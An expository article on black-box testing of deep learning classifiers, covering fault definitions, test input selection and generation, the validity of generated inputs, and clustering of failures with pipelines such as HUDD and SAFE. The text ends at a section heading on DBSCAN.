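# Black-box testing of deep learning systems and the clustering of their failures

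## Failures, faults and root causes in a deep learning system

Deep learning is a way of building software in which a computer derives the rules for a task from examples, instead of a programmer writing them. The resulting software can read handwriting, steer a car or answer questions, but it sometimes makes errors. Black-box testing searches for these errors by giving the system inputs and, usually, looking at its outputs, without examining its inner workings. It can find thousands of errors, more than anyone can study one at a time. Testers therefore use clustering algorithms to group similar errors, hoping that the errors in each group share a cause and that one repair will fix them all. Whether they share a cause depends on what counts as a cause, which is harder to say for a deep learning system than for an ordinary program.

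### Trained models and wrong outputs

A deep learning model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple numerical units. Each unit combines the numbers from the layer before, multiplied by adjustable weights, and passes on a result. To train the network, the developer supplies many labelled examples, such as images of handwritten digits with the correct digit attached, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights so that the outputs move closer to the labels. The result is a large collection of numbers, and nobody can tell from them how the network distinguishes a 7 from a 1. The model under test is a trained network like this, or the larger system around it.

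A test input is typically an example that the developer kept out of training. The tester runs the model on it and compares the output with the right answer, which standard datasets include. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) trained LeNet-5, a small network, on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 1,215 of the 10,000 test images.

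Outside such collections, somebody has to supply the correct answers, and testers call their source an oracle. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) describes supplying them as a main cost of testing, since labelling may take several experts. A simulator can avoid part of that cost. For *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020), Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues worked with a car supplier on a system that detects where a driver is looking. They generated eye images with UnityEyes, which draws each eye from chosen parameters, so they knew the gaze angle in advance. An angle between 67.5 and 112.5 degrees got the label "top center". Simulated eyes are not quite like real ones, though, and the supplier still needs real photographs for the final tests.

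When a model outputs a number instead of a category, the tester has to decide how large an error counts as a failure. *TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) treats a gaze prediction as wrong once it is off by 5 degrees, and a predicted steering angle as wrong once it is off by 0.3 on the scale of the driving dataset. A different threshold would change the number of failures for the same model and images.

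### From a line of code to a set of weights

Suppose a calendar program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. A tester tries 1700, 1800 and 1900 and gets a wrong answer each time. Each wrong answer is a failure, meaning one observed wrong behaviour on one input, and each of the three years is a failure-inducing input. The fault is the defect that causes the failures, here the line of code that leaves out the rule about centuries. Correcting that line removes all three failures, as well as the failure on 2100, which the tester had not tried.

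A root cause is the source of a failure, and removing it removes or reduces the failure. Fahmy and colleagues define it in nearly the same words. In the calendar program, the root cause and the fault are the same, unless one traces the failure further back to the programmer's ignorance of the Gregorian calendar.

An image classifier's failures are as easy to recognise as before, for example when the image shows a 7 and the output is 1. But there may be no faulty line of code. In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) point out that a network can fail even when the code that builds it has no bugs, because of a badly chosen training setting or an unrepresentative training set. They examined 1,059 code changes, bug reports and forum discussions, interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, and identified 92 types of fault. Some are close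 to ordinary bugs. One interviewee had loaded image data with its dimensions in the wrong order, and the program ran anyway. Others concern the data, such as too few examples, wrong labels, or one class being much rarer than the rest. In a follow-up survey of 21 developers, 95 percent had encountered problems with training data, a higher share than for any other category.

Fahmy and colleagues give an example of how far a root cause can be from the failure. A classifier labels most female doctors as nurses because the doctors in its training images were overwhelmingly men. An engineer might notice that the misclassified doctors tend to have long hair, add more images of long-haired doctors, and retrain. The imbalance is in the dataset, its effect is somewhere in the weights, and the clue is in the test images. Any of the three could be called "the problem", but an engineer can change only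 the dataset and the weights, and in practice changes the weights by retraining.

A fault need not have one location, even when somebody knows what went wrong in development. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, took models with a known defect and a known fix, and searched for other fixes by changing one setting at a time, such as the learning rate or the number of layers. They trained every candidate ten times and kept those whose average accuracy matched or beat that of the known fix. They found an average of 69 alternatives for artificial defects and 28 for real ones. One digit classifier had 291, while the search found none for four of the defects. The best conventional tool for locating faults found 31 percent of the faulty settings on average when only the known fix counted as correct, and the top score rose to 61 percent when the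 alternatives also counted.

The comparison is limited because it uses overall accuracy. Two repairs that raise accuracy equally may correct different images, so a tester who cares about one group of failures would not treat them as equivalent.

### Competing definitions of a fault

Researchers have nonetheless needed a working definition of a fault, and they have chosen different ones. Humbatova and colleagues' definition is the closest to ordinary software engineering. As De Vita and colleagues report it, a fault is an inadequacy of a deep learning component for its task that results from a human mistake during development or training. Developers can use the known mistakes as a checklist, but the definition is much less useful to a tester who has only the finished model and cannot see how it was developed or trained. It also fits badly when nobody made an identifiable mistake, such as when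 a model misreads a digit written so carelessly that people also disagree about it.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues call the notion of a fault "elusive" in neural networks. They define a fault as the cause that several wrong predictions share, and estimate faults by clustering those predictions. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) likewise defines faults as distinct root causes of failures. A tester can use this definition without looking inside the model, but can then detect a fault only through its effects. Telling faults apart also depends on when two causes count as the same, which is still disputed.

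The remaining option is to introduce the fault deliberately. De Vita and colleagues define a fault as the defect in the model that is responsible for its misbehaviour, but the faults in their experiments are defects introduced by DeepCrime, a tool that alters the training data or training program before training begins. For example, it might mislabel some of the data or change the learning rate. The resulting model is called a mutant. Training involves chance, so two networks trained with the same unaltered program already disagree on some images, and a single changed answer doesn't show that the alteration had an effect. De Vita and colleagues therefore train the original and the mutant 20 times each. A test set "kills" the mutant if the two groups of models differ in performance by a statistically significant and reasonably large amount.

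Unlike the other definitions, injection gives the experimenter a fault known in advance. Real faults are hard to obtain. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, cite a survey in which only about 3 percent of the deep learning faults reported on two large developer sites could be reproduced. Researchers long assumed that injected faults behave like real ones, as *TensorMutation* (2026) notes. But when Humbatova and colleagues matched their 92 fault types against the injection methods available in 2019, only six had a counterpart. DeepCrime later based its defects on records of real faults, which seems to have made them more realistic. Ahmed and colleagues checked whether the inputs that expose a mutant also expose the corresponding real fault. The match was significantly closer for defects introduced before training, as DeepCrime's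 are, than for changes made directly to a trained network's weights. DeepCrime's mutants are therefore the better substitute of the two, but they are still simplified, because the tool introduces one defect at a time and real faults often combine several.

These definitions can give very different counts for the same model. One of the real cases that Kim and colleagues collected comes from a question on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and its known fix changes the optimiser, the loss function, the batch size, an activation function and the number of training rounds. If each human mistake counts as a fault, this underperforming model has five. De Vita and colleagues observe that a single change to the training procedure, such as a poor choice of starting weights, can do most of its damage among the inputs that were already hardest to learn. If those inputs form several separate regions,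 one mistake will produce several groups of failures, and a tester who groups failures by shared features will report several faults.

### What the tester can see

How much of this a tester can investigate depends on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) takes its terms for access from computer security and software testing. A tester with black-box access can design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access also gives the tester the weights and the activations (the values that the units take on a given input), and lets them train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to information about how developers built the system, such as documentation, source code or training data.

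For testing, the black-box end of this scale needs finer divisions. A tester who has only the inputs can still measure how varied they are. One who also sees the output label knows, for example, that the model predicted 7. With output probabilities, the tester can also see whether the model gave 7 a probability of 0.99, or gave 7 a probability of 0.51 and 1 a probability of 0.48. The second prediction is much more likely to be wrong. A tester with the most access also sees the activations and weights.

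Papers differ on where along this range a method stops being black-box. The 2021 study by Aghababaeyan and colleagues is the strictest. Its measures of a test set must not use the model's internals or training data, or even require running the model. The researchers avoid running the model because doing so with a large model and a large unlabelled collection takes a lot of computation, and because the outputs of an inaccurate model are untrustworthy. In *DeepGD*, two years later, Aghababaeyan and colleagues accept the Gini score, a measure of the model's uncertainty, as black-box because it needs only the output probabilities. De Vita and colleagues classify the same measure as white-box because they consider those probabilities internal, since they come from the softmax layer, the last layer of the network.

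Aghababaeyan and colleagues, however, are stricter about training data. In both papers, they count any method that needs the training set as white-box, whereas De Vita and colleagues build their map of the input space partly from training images and describe the approach as completely black-box.

Black-box testing is most usefully defined broadly, as testing that uses inputs, and sometimes outputs, but not the model's weights or internal activations. Under this definition, the Gini score qualifies whenever the system returns probabilities, which not every system does. Two black-box methods may therefore have quite different amounts of information available to them. De Vita and colleagues compared two such methods on mutants of a digit classifier. Of the images picked using the Gini score, 45 percent were ones that the mutant got wrong more often than the original did. For the same number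 of images picked from their own map, without probabilities, the figure was about 25 percent.

### Why counting failures misleads

The simplest way to judge a test set is to count the failures it produces. Suppose two sets of 100 images each are run on the same digit classifier, and the cause of every failure is known.

| Cause | Failures in set A | Failures in set B |
|---|---|---|
| A 7 with a crossbar, read as 2 | 6 | 1 |
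| A 4 with a closed top, read as 9 | 2 | 1 |
| A faint 1, read as 7 | 0 | 1 |
| A slanted 5, read as 6 | 0 | 1 |
| **All failures** | **8** | **4** |
| **Distinct causes** | **2** | **4** |

Set B leads a developer to all four problems with half as many failures as set A, which leads to only two, crossed sevens and closed fours. By the usual count, A is still twice as good at exposing errors, because its failure rate is 8 percent and B's is 4 percent. Five of A's six crossed sevens add little to what the first one showed, so if each label costs money, most of the money spent labeling the six is wasted.

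Testers of conventional software have long reasoned this way and try to find as many distinct faults as they can. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues apply the argument to deep learning, calling comparisons of test methods by failure rate "highly misleading". Aghababaeyan and colleagues came to the same view in 2021 after preliminary experiments in which they found no significant correlation between a test set's failure rate and how varied its images were. They suspected that redundant failures were hiding a connection, which is plausible, but the experiments did not rule out the possibility that variety had nothing to do with failure.

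A failure rate measured on a sample that resembles real mail is useful for estimating how often the classifier will err in a post office. If crossed sevens are common in that mail, six failures caused by them are a reasonable warning of frequent errors. But the failure rate is misleading when used to rank test sets, or the methods that select them, by how much they reveal about what is wrong with the model.

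That requires the left-hand column of the table, which is blank in real testing. The tester has the failing images, the wrong outputs and perhaps some probabilities, and has to infer the causes from them, most often by treating each cluster of similar failures as representing one fault.

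## Finding inputs that make the system fail

A tester with a large pool of unlabelled inputs, such as a month of scanned mail, can look for failures by selecting the inputs most worth labelling. Another way is to generate new inputs, usually by changing existing ones until the model gives a wrong answer. Selected inputs are ones that really occur, but people have to label them. A generated input inherits the label of the original, so nobody has to label it, but the changes may have made that label wrong.

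### Selecting a varied set

A tester who wants to avoid labelling redundant failures needs a measure of how varied a set of images is. Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared three such measures in a 2021 study.

Each measure starts from feature vectors, lists of numbers that represent the images so that similar images have similar lists. VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet (over 14 million labelled photographs), produces these vectors. The testing is still black-box because the activations are read from VGG-16, not from the model under test. The researchers rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1 so that features with large values don't dominate.

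Geometric diversity treats each feature vector as an arrow and measures the volume that the arrows span. If V is a table with one row per image and one column per feature, the geometric diversity of the set S is

G(S) = det(V Vᵀ)

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and det is the determinant. The result is the square of the volume. Take two images with two features each. For the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the product V Vᵀ has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its determinant is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1. For (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), the rows are (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.82), and the determinant is 0.82 − 0.81 = 0.01. The first two arrows are the sides of a square with area 1. The other two point in nearly the same direction and span a thin parallelogram with area 0.1.

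Measuring volume has two drawbacks. If two images have identical feature vectors, the shape is flat and the score is zero, however varied the other images are, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. A set with more images than features also scores zero, just as three arrows drawn on a sheet of paper enclose no volume. Because real features partly repeat one another and only the linearly independent ones count (those that cannot be obtained by scaling and adding others), the set should be smaller than the number of features. For a larger set, Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest using a VGG-16 layer with more features.

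The second measure, standard deviation, is simpler. It computes how far each feature typically lies from its average across the set, and combines the results into one number. But it can score a set with duplicates above a set without them. Suppose each image has a single feature. A set with values 0, 0, 1 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, while a set with values 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.37. The first set scores higher even though it contains only two different images.

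Normalised compression distance, the third measure, works because a compression program stores repeated material in little space. For two files, it is the compressed size of both together minus the smaller of their separate compressed sizes, all divided by the larger. If each file compresses to 100 kilobytes alone and the two compress to 110 together, the distance is 0.1, so the second file adds little. If they compress to 200 together, the distance is 1. For larger sets, the calculation also involves subsets, which makes it slow.

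To test which measure tracks actual variety, Aghababaeyan and colleagues built image sets whose variety they controlled. From CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they drew 20 sets of 100 deer images and scored each set. They then replaced half of each set with trucks, scored it again, and kept adding one class at a time, in equal shares, until all ten were present. They did the same with MNIST digits. Geometric diversity rose with every added class. Standard deviation mostly rose, but dipped slightly at seven classes on MNIST and between nine and ten on CIFAR-10. Normalised compression distance barely changed, with averages between 0.9895 and 0.9913, and took about an hour to compute for each set of 100 images. The researchers dropped it, but acknowledged that another compressor or image format might have worked better.

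The experiment is a fair test of the compression measure, and the measure failed. It is an easier test for geometric diversity, because VGG-16 was trained to distinguish classes of object, so its features should respond when a truck is added to a set of deer. The experiment doesn't show whether they respond as well to differences within a class, such as sevens with and without a crossbar, which would be a harder test.

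### Selecting inputs the model is unsure about

A tester who can run the model and see its output probabilities can look for likely failures directly. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, ranked inputs by a score that is highest when the model divides its probability evenly among the classes:

score = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gives to the N classes. The score is the chance that two labels drawn at random from those probabilities would differ, since the sum of squares is the chance that they would be the same. With three classes, an output of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) scores 1 − (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.64) = 0.34. An output of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) scores 0.54, and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) scores 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.67 for three equal probabilities. The tester labels the inputs with the highest scores first.

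DeepGini doesn't need the weights or the correct labels, but the model must run on every input in the pool. Feng and colleagues consider this computation negligible compared with labelling, and note that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. Their program scored and sorted the 10,000 MNIST test images in under half a second. On a scale from 0, where every failure comes last, to 1, where every failure comes first, the resulting order scored 0.984 with the LeNet-5 network.

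DeepGini gives low priority to confident errors. If the model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.99, the image scores about 0.02 at most and ranks near the bottom of the list with the easy images. DeepGini also scores each image separately, so the top of the list can fill up with crossed sevens. Aghababaeyan and colleagues' later method, DeepGD, addresses this by using geometric diversity alongside the uncertainty score.

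### Neuron coverage, the white-box rival

Many researchers expected that looking inside the network would work better than either approach. Programmers have long measured code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs, because tests cannot reveal bugs in lines they never run. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) pointed out that this measure is almost useless for a neural network, where a single random input often runs all of the code. They proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's units (neurons) whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. In their illustration, a network that tells faces from cars has one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. Ordinary test images rarely activate both, so a tester may never discover that the network classifies a clown as a car.

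Neuron coverage requires access to the activations, but its greater weakness is that a few images can reach the maximum coverage. Feng and colleagues found that 22 of the 10,000 MNIST test images achieved as much coverage as the whole set at a threshold of 0.75, and one image was enough at a threshold of 0. Once those images have been chosen, neuron coverage provides no basis for ranking the rest. On their scale from 0 to 1, ordering images by neuron coverage scored 0.638 at the threshold of 0 and 0.385 at the threshold of 0.75, while a random order would score about 0.5.

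In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared all of these measures except compression distance. Their classification tests covered digits, film reviews and Android apps, in 22 combinations of model and test data, some with deliberately distorted inputs. They used each measure to select 50, 100, 150 or 200 inputs, so the averages below are out of 125, the mean of those four sizes.

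| Selection measure | What it uses | Average failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-based surprise | activations, training data | 105 |
| DeepGini | output probabilities | 59 |
| Geometric diversity | inputs | 16 |
| Standard deviation | inputs | 16 |
| Random choice | nothing | 16 |
| Neuron coverage | activations | 9 |

Distance-based surprise is the best measure for finding failures. It picks the inputs whose activations differ most from those of the training data, so a black-box tester, who cannot see activations, cannot use it. Among the measures such a tester can use, DeepGini finds failures best. The diversity measures do no better than chance at finding failures, but this counts less against them because their purpose is to reveal more distinct faults.

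Neuron coverage did badly in classification but well in eight tests on predicting steering angles, where it found 66 failures on average, compared with 38 for random choice. DeepGini cannot be used in those tests because it needs class probabilities, which a model that outputs an angle does not produce.

### Changing an input until the model fails

A pool of test inputs may contain few failures, or none of some kinds. A classifier with 99 percent accuracy misclassifies only about 100 of 10,000 test images. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduced DeepJanus, a tool that produces failures by altering inputs the model handles correctly.

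Suppose a tester wants to find fives that a digit classifier misclassifies. The search starts from a seed, here an MNIST image of a 5 that the model classifies correctly. DeepJanus converts the image into smooth curves whose shape depends on a few control points. It then moves a randomly chosen control point a short distance and redraws the digit as an ordinary image. Because the curves stay smooth, the lines still look like pen strokes after a small change. Tools that alter pixels directly, such as the earlier DLFuzz, tend to produce noisy or blurred copies of the seed.

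Most changes don't cause a failure, so the search uses a fitness score to measure how close each one comes. Here, the score is the probability the model gives to the correct digit minus the highest probability it gives to any other. If the model gives the seed a probability of 0.80 for 5, the correct digit, and 0.15 for 6, the score is 0.65. A change that brings the probabilities to 0.50 and 0.42 lowers the score to 0.08, so the search keeps this version and changes it further. A score below zero means the model has misclassified the image. DeepJanus works on a population of 100 candidates and stops after 4,000 rounds of change and selection. A simpler search can stop at the first failure or when its time runs out.

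DeepJanus keeps searching after the first failure because it aims to find the border where the model starts to fail. Each candidate is a pair of images made from one seed, and the tool looks for pairs of two nearly identical images in which the model gets one right and the other wrong. Riccio and Tonella call the collection of such pairs the frontier of behaviours. To find them, the tool multiplies the scores of the two images and tries to make the product small. For example, scores of 0.65 and 0.08 give 0.052. A negative score means the model got that image wrong, and when exactly one score is negative, the tool assigns the pair the best possible value, −1. The search uses the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

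Random changes waste many attempts. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) directs the changes with a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influence the model's prediction. It tends to choose control points near the hot areas and, in its most effective versions, moves them towards the centre of the heat. After each change it checks only whether the model fails, without using a fitness score. Chen and colleagues ran it on nearly 2,000 MNIST seeds and compared it with DeepJanus's random choice of point and direction. After 200 changes, one version of XMutant had turned 77 percent of the seeds into failures, compared with 15 percent for random changes. After 1,000 changes, the figures were 99 and 70 percent. Computing the heatmaps made each step 87 percent slower, a small drawback given the gain.

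These heatmaps require the network's weights because they depend on gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes inside the network. Chen and colleagues also tried LIME, which needs only outputs. It estimates the influence of each part of an input by running the model on many altered copies. On film reviews, LIME produced failures from 76 percent of the seeds after 100 changes, compared with 32 percent for random changes. But each step took more than 200 times as long, so a tester without the weights would find failures sooner by making random changes.

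### Searching the latent space of a generator

Photographs of deer are harder to describe with control points than handwritten digits are, so researchers use a generator, a second network that produces an image from a list of numbers called a latent code. Nearby codes give similar images, so a search can change the code instead of the pixels. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) rejects variational autoencoders because they produce low-quality images, and conventional generative adversarial networks because changing one visible feature tends to change others too. Its tool, like several other recent ones, uses StyleGAN, which separates the features better.

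Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, describe a search of this kind. It generates a picture of a known class, such as a deer, and checks that the classifier labels it correctly with enough confidence. It then finds the classes that the classifier ranks as next most likely, such as a horse, and mixes part of the horse's latent code into the deer's. A mixing weight of 0 leaves the deer unchanged, and a weight of 1 replaces that part of its code completely. If a weight of 0.5 changes the prediction, the search tries 0.25 next; otherwise it tries 0.75. It keeps halving the interval for a fixed number of steps to find the smallest weight at which the classifier no longer predicts "deer" while the picture still closely resembles the original. This binary search replaces the gradual improvement in DeepJanus.

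*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) simplifies the procedure further. It pairs each seed with reference points, or anchors, from other classes and makes a single altered code for each pair. It avoids repeated refinement, arguing that optimisation pulls the search towards particular solutions.

### When a generated failure is not a failure

A neural network gives an answer for any image of the right size, including a meaningless scribble. A search for failures works by lowering the probability of the correct digit, and one reliable way to do this for a 5 is to make the image look less like a 5. The resulting image may be illegible, or it may be a clear 6, which the model correctly classifies as a 6 but the test records as a failure because the seed was a 5.

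Riccio and Tonella showed people 90 misclassified digits that DeepJanus had generated for a classifier with 99 percent accuracy, and the people misread 21 of them. For a deliberately undertrained classifier with 84 percent accuracy, they misread 8 of 90. Riccio and Tonella take the difference as evidence that the better model fails mainly on digits that are hard for anyone. On that view, unreadable images at the frontier are a sign of a good model. They are still a problem for a tester who wants failures to repair, because retraining on a 6 labelled as 5 would teach the model an error.

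A later and larger study, *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022), tested five generators on three classification tasks, using 220 human assessors and two automated validators. The validators accepted 84 percent of the generated inputs, but the inputs did not always keep their expected label. An automated validator accepted about 95 percent of XMutant's misclassified digits. Ten people recognised about 90 percent as digits of some kind, but only about 70 percent as the digit shown in the seed. The validator checks whether an image resembles the original dataset, so a clear 6 passes even if the seed showed a different digit. Up to three in ten of XMutant's failures on digits may therefore be errors in the label, not the model.

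Longer searches can produce less valid inputs. In the same experiment, the validity of digits made by random changes fell as the number of changes grew, and the automated validator showed a steep drop after 200 changes. XMutant does better partly because it usually finds a failure before the digit has changed much.

Generators offer a more direct control, called truncation, which pulls every latent code towards the average one:

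w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Here w is the original code, w̄ the average code and w′ the result. With ψ = 1 nothing changes, and with ψ = 0.6 the code keeps 60 percent of its distance from the average. Lowering ψ makes the images more typical, and so more believable, but also more alike. Merabishvili and colleagues collected 25 generated MNIST digits at each setting and asked people which were valid, meaning plausible examples of their class. The number of valid digits rose from 11 without truncation to 20 at ψ = 0.6, while a measure of the visual differences among them fell from 0.194 to 0.152. On CIFAR-10 the number of valid images rose from 13 to 17. With only 25 images per setting, differences of a few images mean little, but the rise on MNIST is large.

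A fixed setting applies the same truncation to every seed, including those that don't need it, so Merabishvili and colleagues also tried an adaptive version that reduces ψ step by step only until the seed becomes acceptable. On MNIST, it produced 15 valid failures from 161 seeds, compared with 11 from 504 without truncation, and its images were more varied than those of any fixed setting. On CIFAR-10, it produced 13 valid images from 255 seeds, about the same as with no truncation.

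All of these methods still need a person to look at the images. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, for example, treats a changed prediction as "a testing signal rather than a definitive semantic error". Generating images therefore saves less labelling than it appears to, because somebody has to check the labels that the images inherited.

### Why searches return near-copies

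Once a search has found one failure, the easiest way to find another is to change the input slightly. If moving the top of a 5 slightly to the left makes the model classify it as a 6, moving it a little further probably does too. Selecting candidates by fitness produces even more of these near-duplicates, because the successful candidates leave the most descendants, which take over the population. In preliminary runs of DeepJanus without a reward for variety, Riccio and Tonella found that the search got stuck and covered only a tiny part of the frontier. DeepXplore, an earlier system, generates inputs on which several similar networks disagree. Pei and colleagues warned that searching for disagreement alone might expose the same root cause repeatedly, so they also rewarded neuron coverage.

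DeepJanus adds a second fitness score that rewards a pair for being far from the pairs already found and for having members that are close together. It also keeps an archive of frontier pairs, and when a new pair is too close to an archived one, it keeps only the pair whose members are more similar. Finally, it regularly replaces some of the worst candidates with new ones, preferably made from seeds that have not yet produced anything in the archive.

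These defences spread the failures out, but they also let the tester partly decide how many failures the search returns. The archive needs a threshold for how close two inputs can be, and Riccio and Tonella advise adjusting it until the archive has the desired size. For digits, the archive measures distance by comparing pixels, so it can keep two sevens with crossbars at different heights even if the model misreads them for the same reason.

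## How failing inputs are grouped: features, reduction and clustering

In *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) tested a network that classifies the position of a driver's head. It misclassified 1,580 of 2,825 simulated images. Someone sorting the misclassified images by hand could easily overlook a pattern that appears in only ten of them.

Researchers automate the sorting of failures with a pipeline. The tester collects the failures, turns each one into a feature vector, usually shortens the vectors, and runs a clustering algorithm on them. Different settings produce different groupings, so the tester also needs a way to choose among them.

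### Three early designs

Later pipelines mostly recombine parts of three early ones. Fahmy and colleagues developed the first, HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs, or deep neural networks), for their work with the car supplier. They reasoned that if two failures have the same root cause, the same neurons should be responsible for both.

HUDD measures responsibility with layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique starts from the score of the class that the network predicted and passes it backwards, layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to what it contributed. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 8, and two neurons in the layer before contributed 3 and 1 to its input, they receive 6 and 2. The relevance scores of all the neurons in a layer form a heatmap. HUDD compares the heatmaps of every pair of failing images, number by number, and groups images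 whose heatmaps are similar. It repeats this for every layer and keeps the layer that gives the tightest clusters.

HUDD needs the network's weights and activations, and a company that buys a finished network may have neither. Its heatmaps are also large. For one layer of AlexNet, the network behind several of the supplier's systems, each heatmap has 169 × 256 = 43,264 numbers. Only a few neurons may matter for a particular failure, so thousands of tiny differences between the other neurons can outweigh the few large differences that matter.

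These problems led Attaoui and colleagues to introduce SAFE (Safety Analysis based on Feature Extraction), a black-box pipeline, in 2022. SAFE describes each failing image with features from VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, so it doesn't need access to the internals of the model under test.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues wanted to count faults to compare test methods, whereas HUDD and SAFE help engineers understand and repair a system. They also used VGG-16, but they added information about the wrong prediction and chose different algorithms for the later steps.

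| | HUDD | SAFE | Aghababaeyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of failures | test set | test set | test and training sets |
| Features | heatmap of one layer | 512 from VGG-16 | 512 from VGG-16, true class, predicted class |
| Reduction | none | PCA, to 256 | UMAP |
| Clustering | hierarchical | DBSCAN | HDBSCAN |
| What it reads from the model under test | weights and activations | nothing beyond which images fail | predicted class |

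HUDD and SAFE can produce very different numbers of clusters for the same system. On a network that detects whether a person is wearing glasses, HUDD found 14 clusters and SAFE found 2. On one that detects closed eyes, HUDD again found 14, while SAFE found between 21 and 33 over ten trainings of the network, with a median of 26. The failures varied a little between trainings, but not nearly enough to explain a difference between 14 clusters and 2, so at most one of those numbers can be the number of root causes.

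### Collecting the failures

The first step uses labelled inputs and the model's outputs to identify the inputs on which the model fails. Errors in this step carry through to the final clusters. For example, generated images that inherited a wrong label are counted as failures, and enough of them will form a cluster that doesn't reflect a fault in the model.

A cause also has to produce enough failures to form a cluster. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of ten images in which the eye is in an unusual position. A setting of the clustering algorithm determines whether those ten form a cluster or are left unclustered.

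Aghababaeyan and colleagues enlarge the collection by adding the training images that the trained model still gets wrong. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, this adds 8,055 failures to the 1,215 from the test set, so training images make up 87 percent of the total and largely determine where the clusters lie. For a network that reads house numbers from street photographs, training images make up only 5 percent (151 of 3,160). The extra images help fill out thin clusters, but many testers don't have the training set. Aghababaeyan and colleagues need it only to form the clusters they use to judge test methods, not to run the methods they propose.

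The collection of failures also depends partly on chance. When Attaoui and colleagues trained the closed-eye detector ten times on different splits of the same data, the number of failures ranged from 409 to 557.

### Turning failures into features

The second step turns each failing input into a feature vector. For SAFE, the tester converts each image to the 224 × 224 pixels that VGG-16 accepts, runs VGG-16 on it and stores 512 activations. For text, the tester can use a language network such as BERT in the same way.

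VGG-16 features represent what is in a picture, which may have little to do with why another network failed on it. Photos of two drivers against the same car seat may have similar feature vectors even if the model failed on one because of the lighting and on the other because of a hidden eye. HUDD's heatmaps have an advantage here because they come from the model under test. Fahmy and colleagues point out that its inner layers can ignore the background, so the heatmaps reflect what mattered for the prediction.

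Adding the true and predicted classes as features, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues do, restores some information about the failure. Two sevens may look alike, but if the model classified one as a 1 and the other as a 2, the errors may have different causes. But these features can also separate failures that share a cause. One of HUDD's clusters contains eyes looking straight ahead. The gaze classifier had eight classes for directions around the edge and none for the middle, so it labelled some of these eyes "top center" and others "top left". The missing class caused both errors, but using the predicted class as a feature would tend to separate them.

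A smaller problem is how the vector encodes the classes. Aghababaeyan and colleagues use one number for each of the two classes, which makes 514 features in all. If the classes are numbered 0 to 9, class 7 is six units from class 1 but only one from class 8, although the order of the classes usually means nothing. How much this matters depends on how the tester scales these two numbers relative to the other 512.

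### Shortening the vectors

Most pipelines then use dimensionality reduction to shorten the vectors, sometimes to only two numbers each. With hundreds of features, even a few thousand failures are spread so thinly that an algorithm that looks for crowded regions may find none.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The tester keeps the first few directions and discards the rest. If points on a sheet of paper lie close to a sloping line, PCA can replace their two coordinates with one, the position along the line. The method is fast, but it works only with straight directions. It may also discard a small feature, such as a crossbar on a 7, that varies little across the whole collection, even if that feature caused the failures.

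UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) keeps track of neighbours instead. It draws a circle around each point, just large enough to reach a set number of neighbours, so the circles are smaller where points are crowded. It then links the point to those neighbours, more strongly to the closer ones. Finally, it places the points in a space with fewer dimensions and moves them until the links there resemble the original ones as closely as possible.

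Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) note in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* that UMAP does not preserve density. This is because the size of the circle adapts to the surroundings. Ten loosely similar failures can therefore end up looking as compact as ten closely similar ones. UMAP also links an isolated failure to its nearest neighbours, however far away they are, so the failure may land beside a group that it barely resembles. Both effects matter because the next step usually looks for dense regions.

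The evidence on which method is better is mixed. While designing SAFE, Attaoui and colleagues compared several reduction methods by the silhouette score, a measure of how compact and well separated the clusters are. UMAP and PCA scored about equally and better than the others, and they chose PCA because it was much faster. They then tried keeping different numbers of components, in powers of two from 2 to 256. The best score came with 256, but that was the largest number they tried, so a larger one might have scored better. In the 2023 study, they kept only 10 after preliminary runs on the head-position system with another clustering algorithm, K-means. The best number evidently depends on the rest of the pipeline, so a tester can't simply copy it from a paper.

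### Forming clusters with DBSCAN

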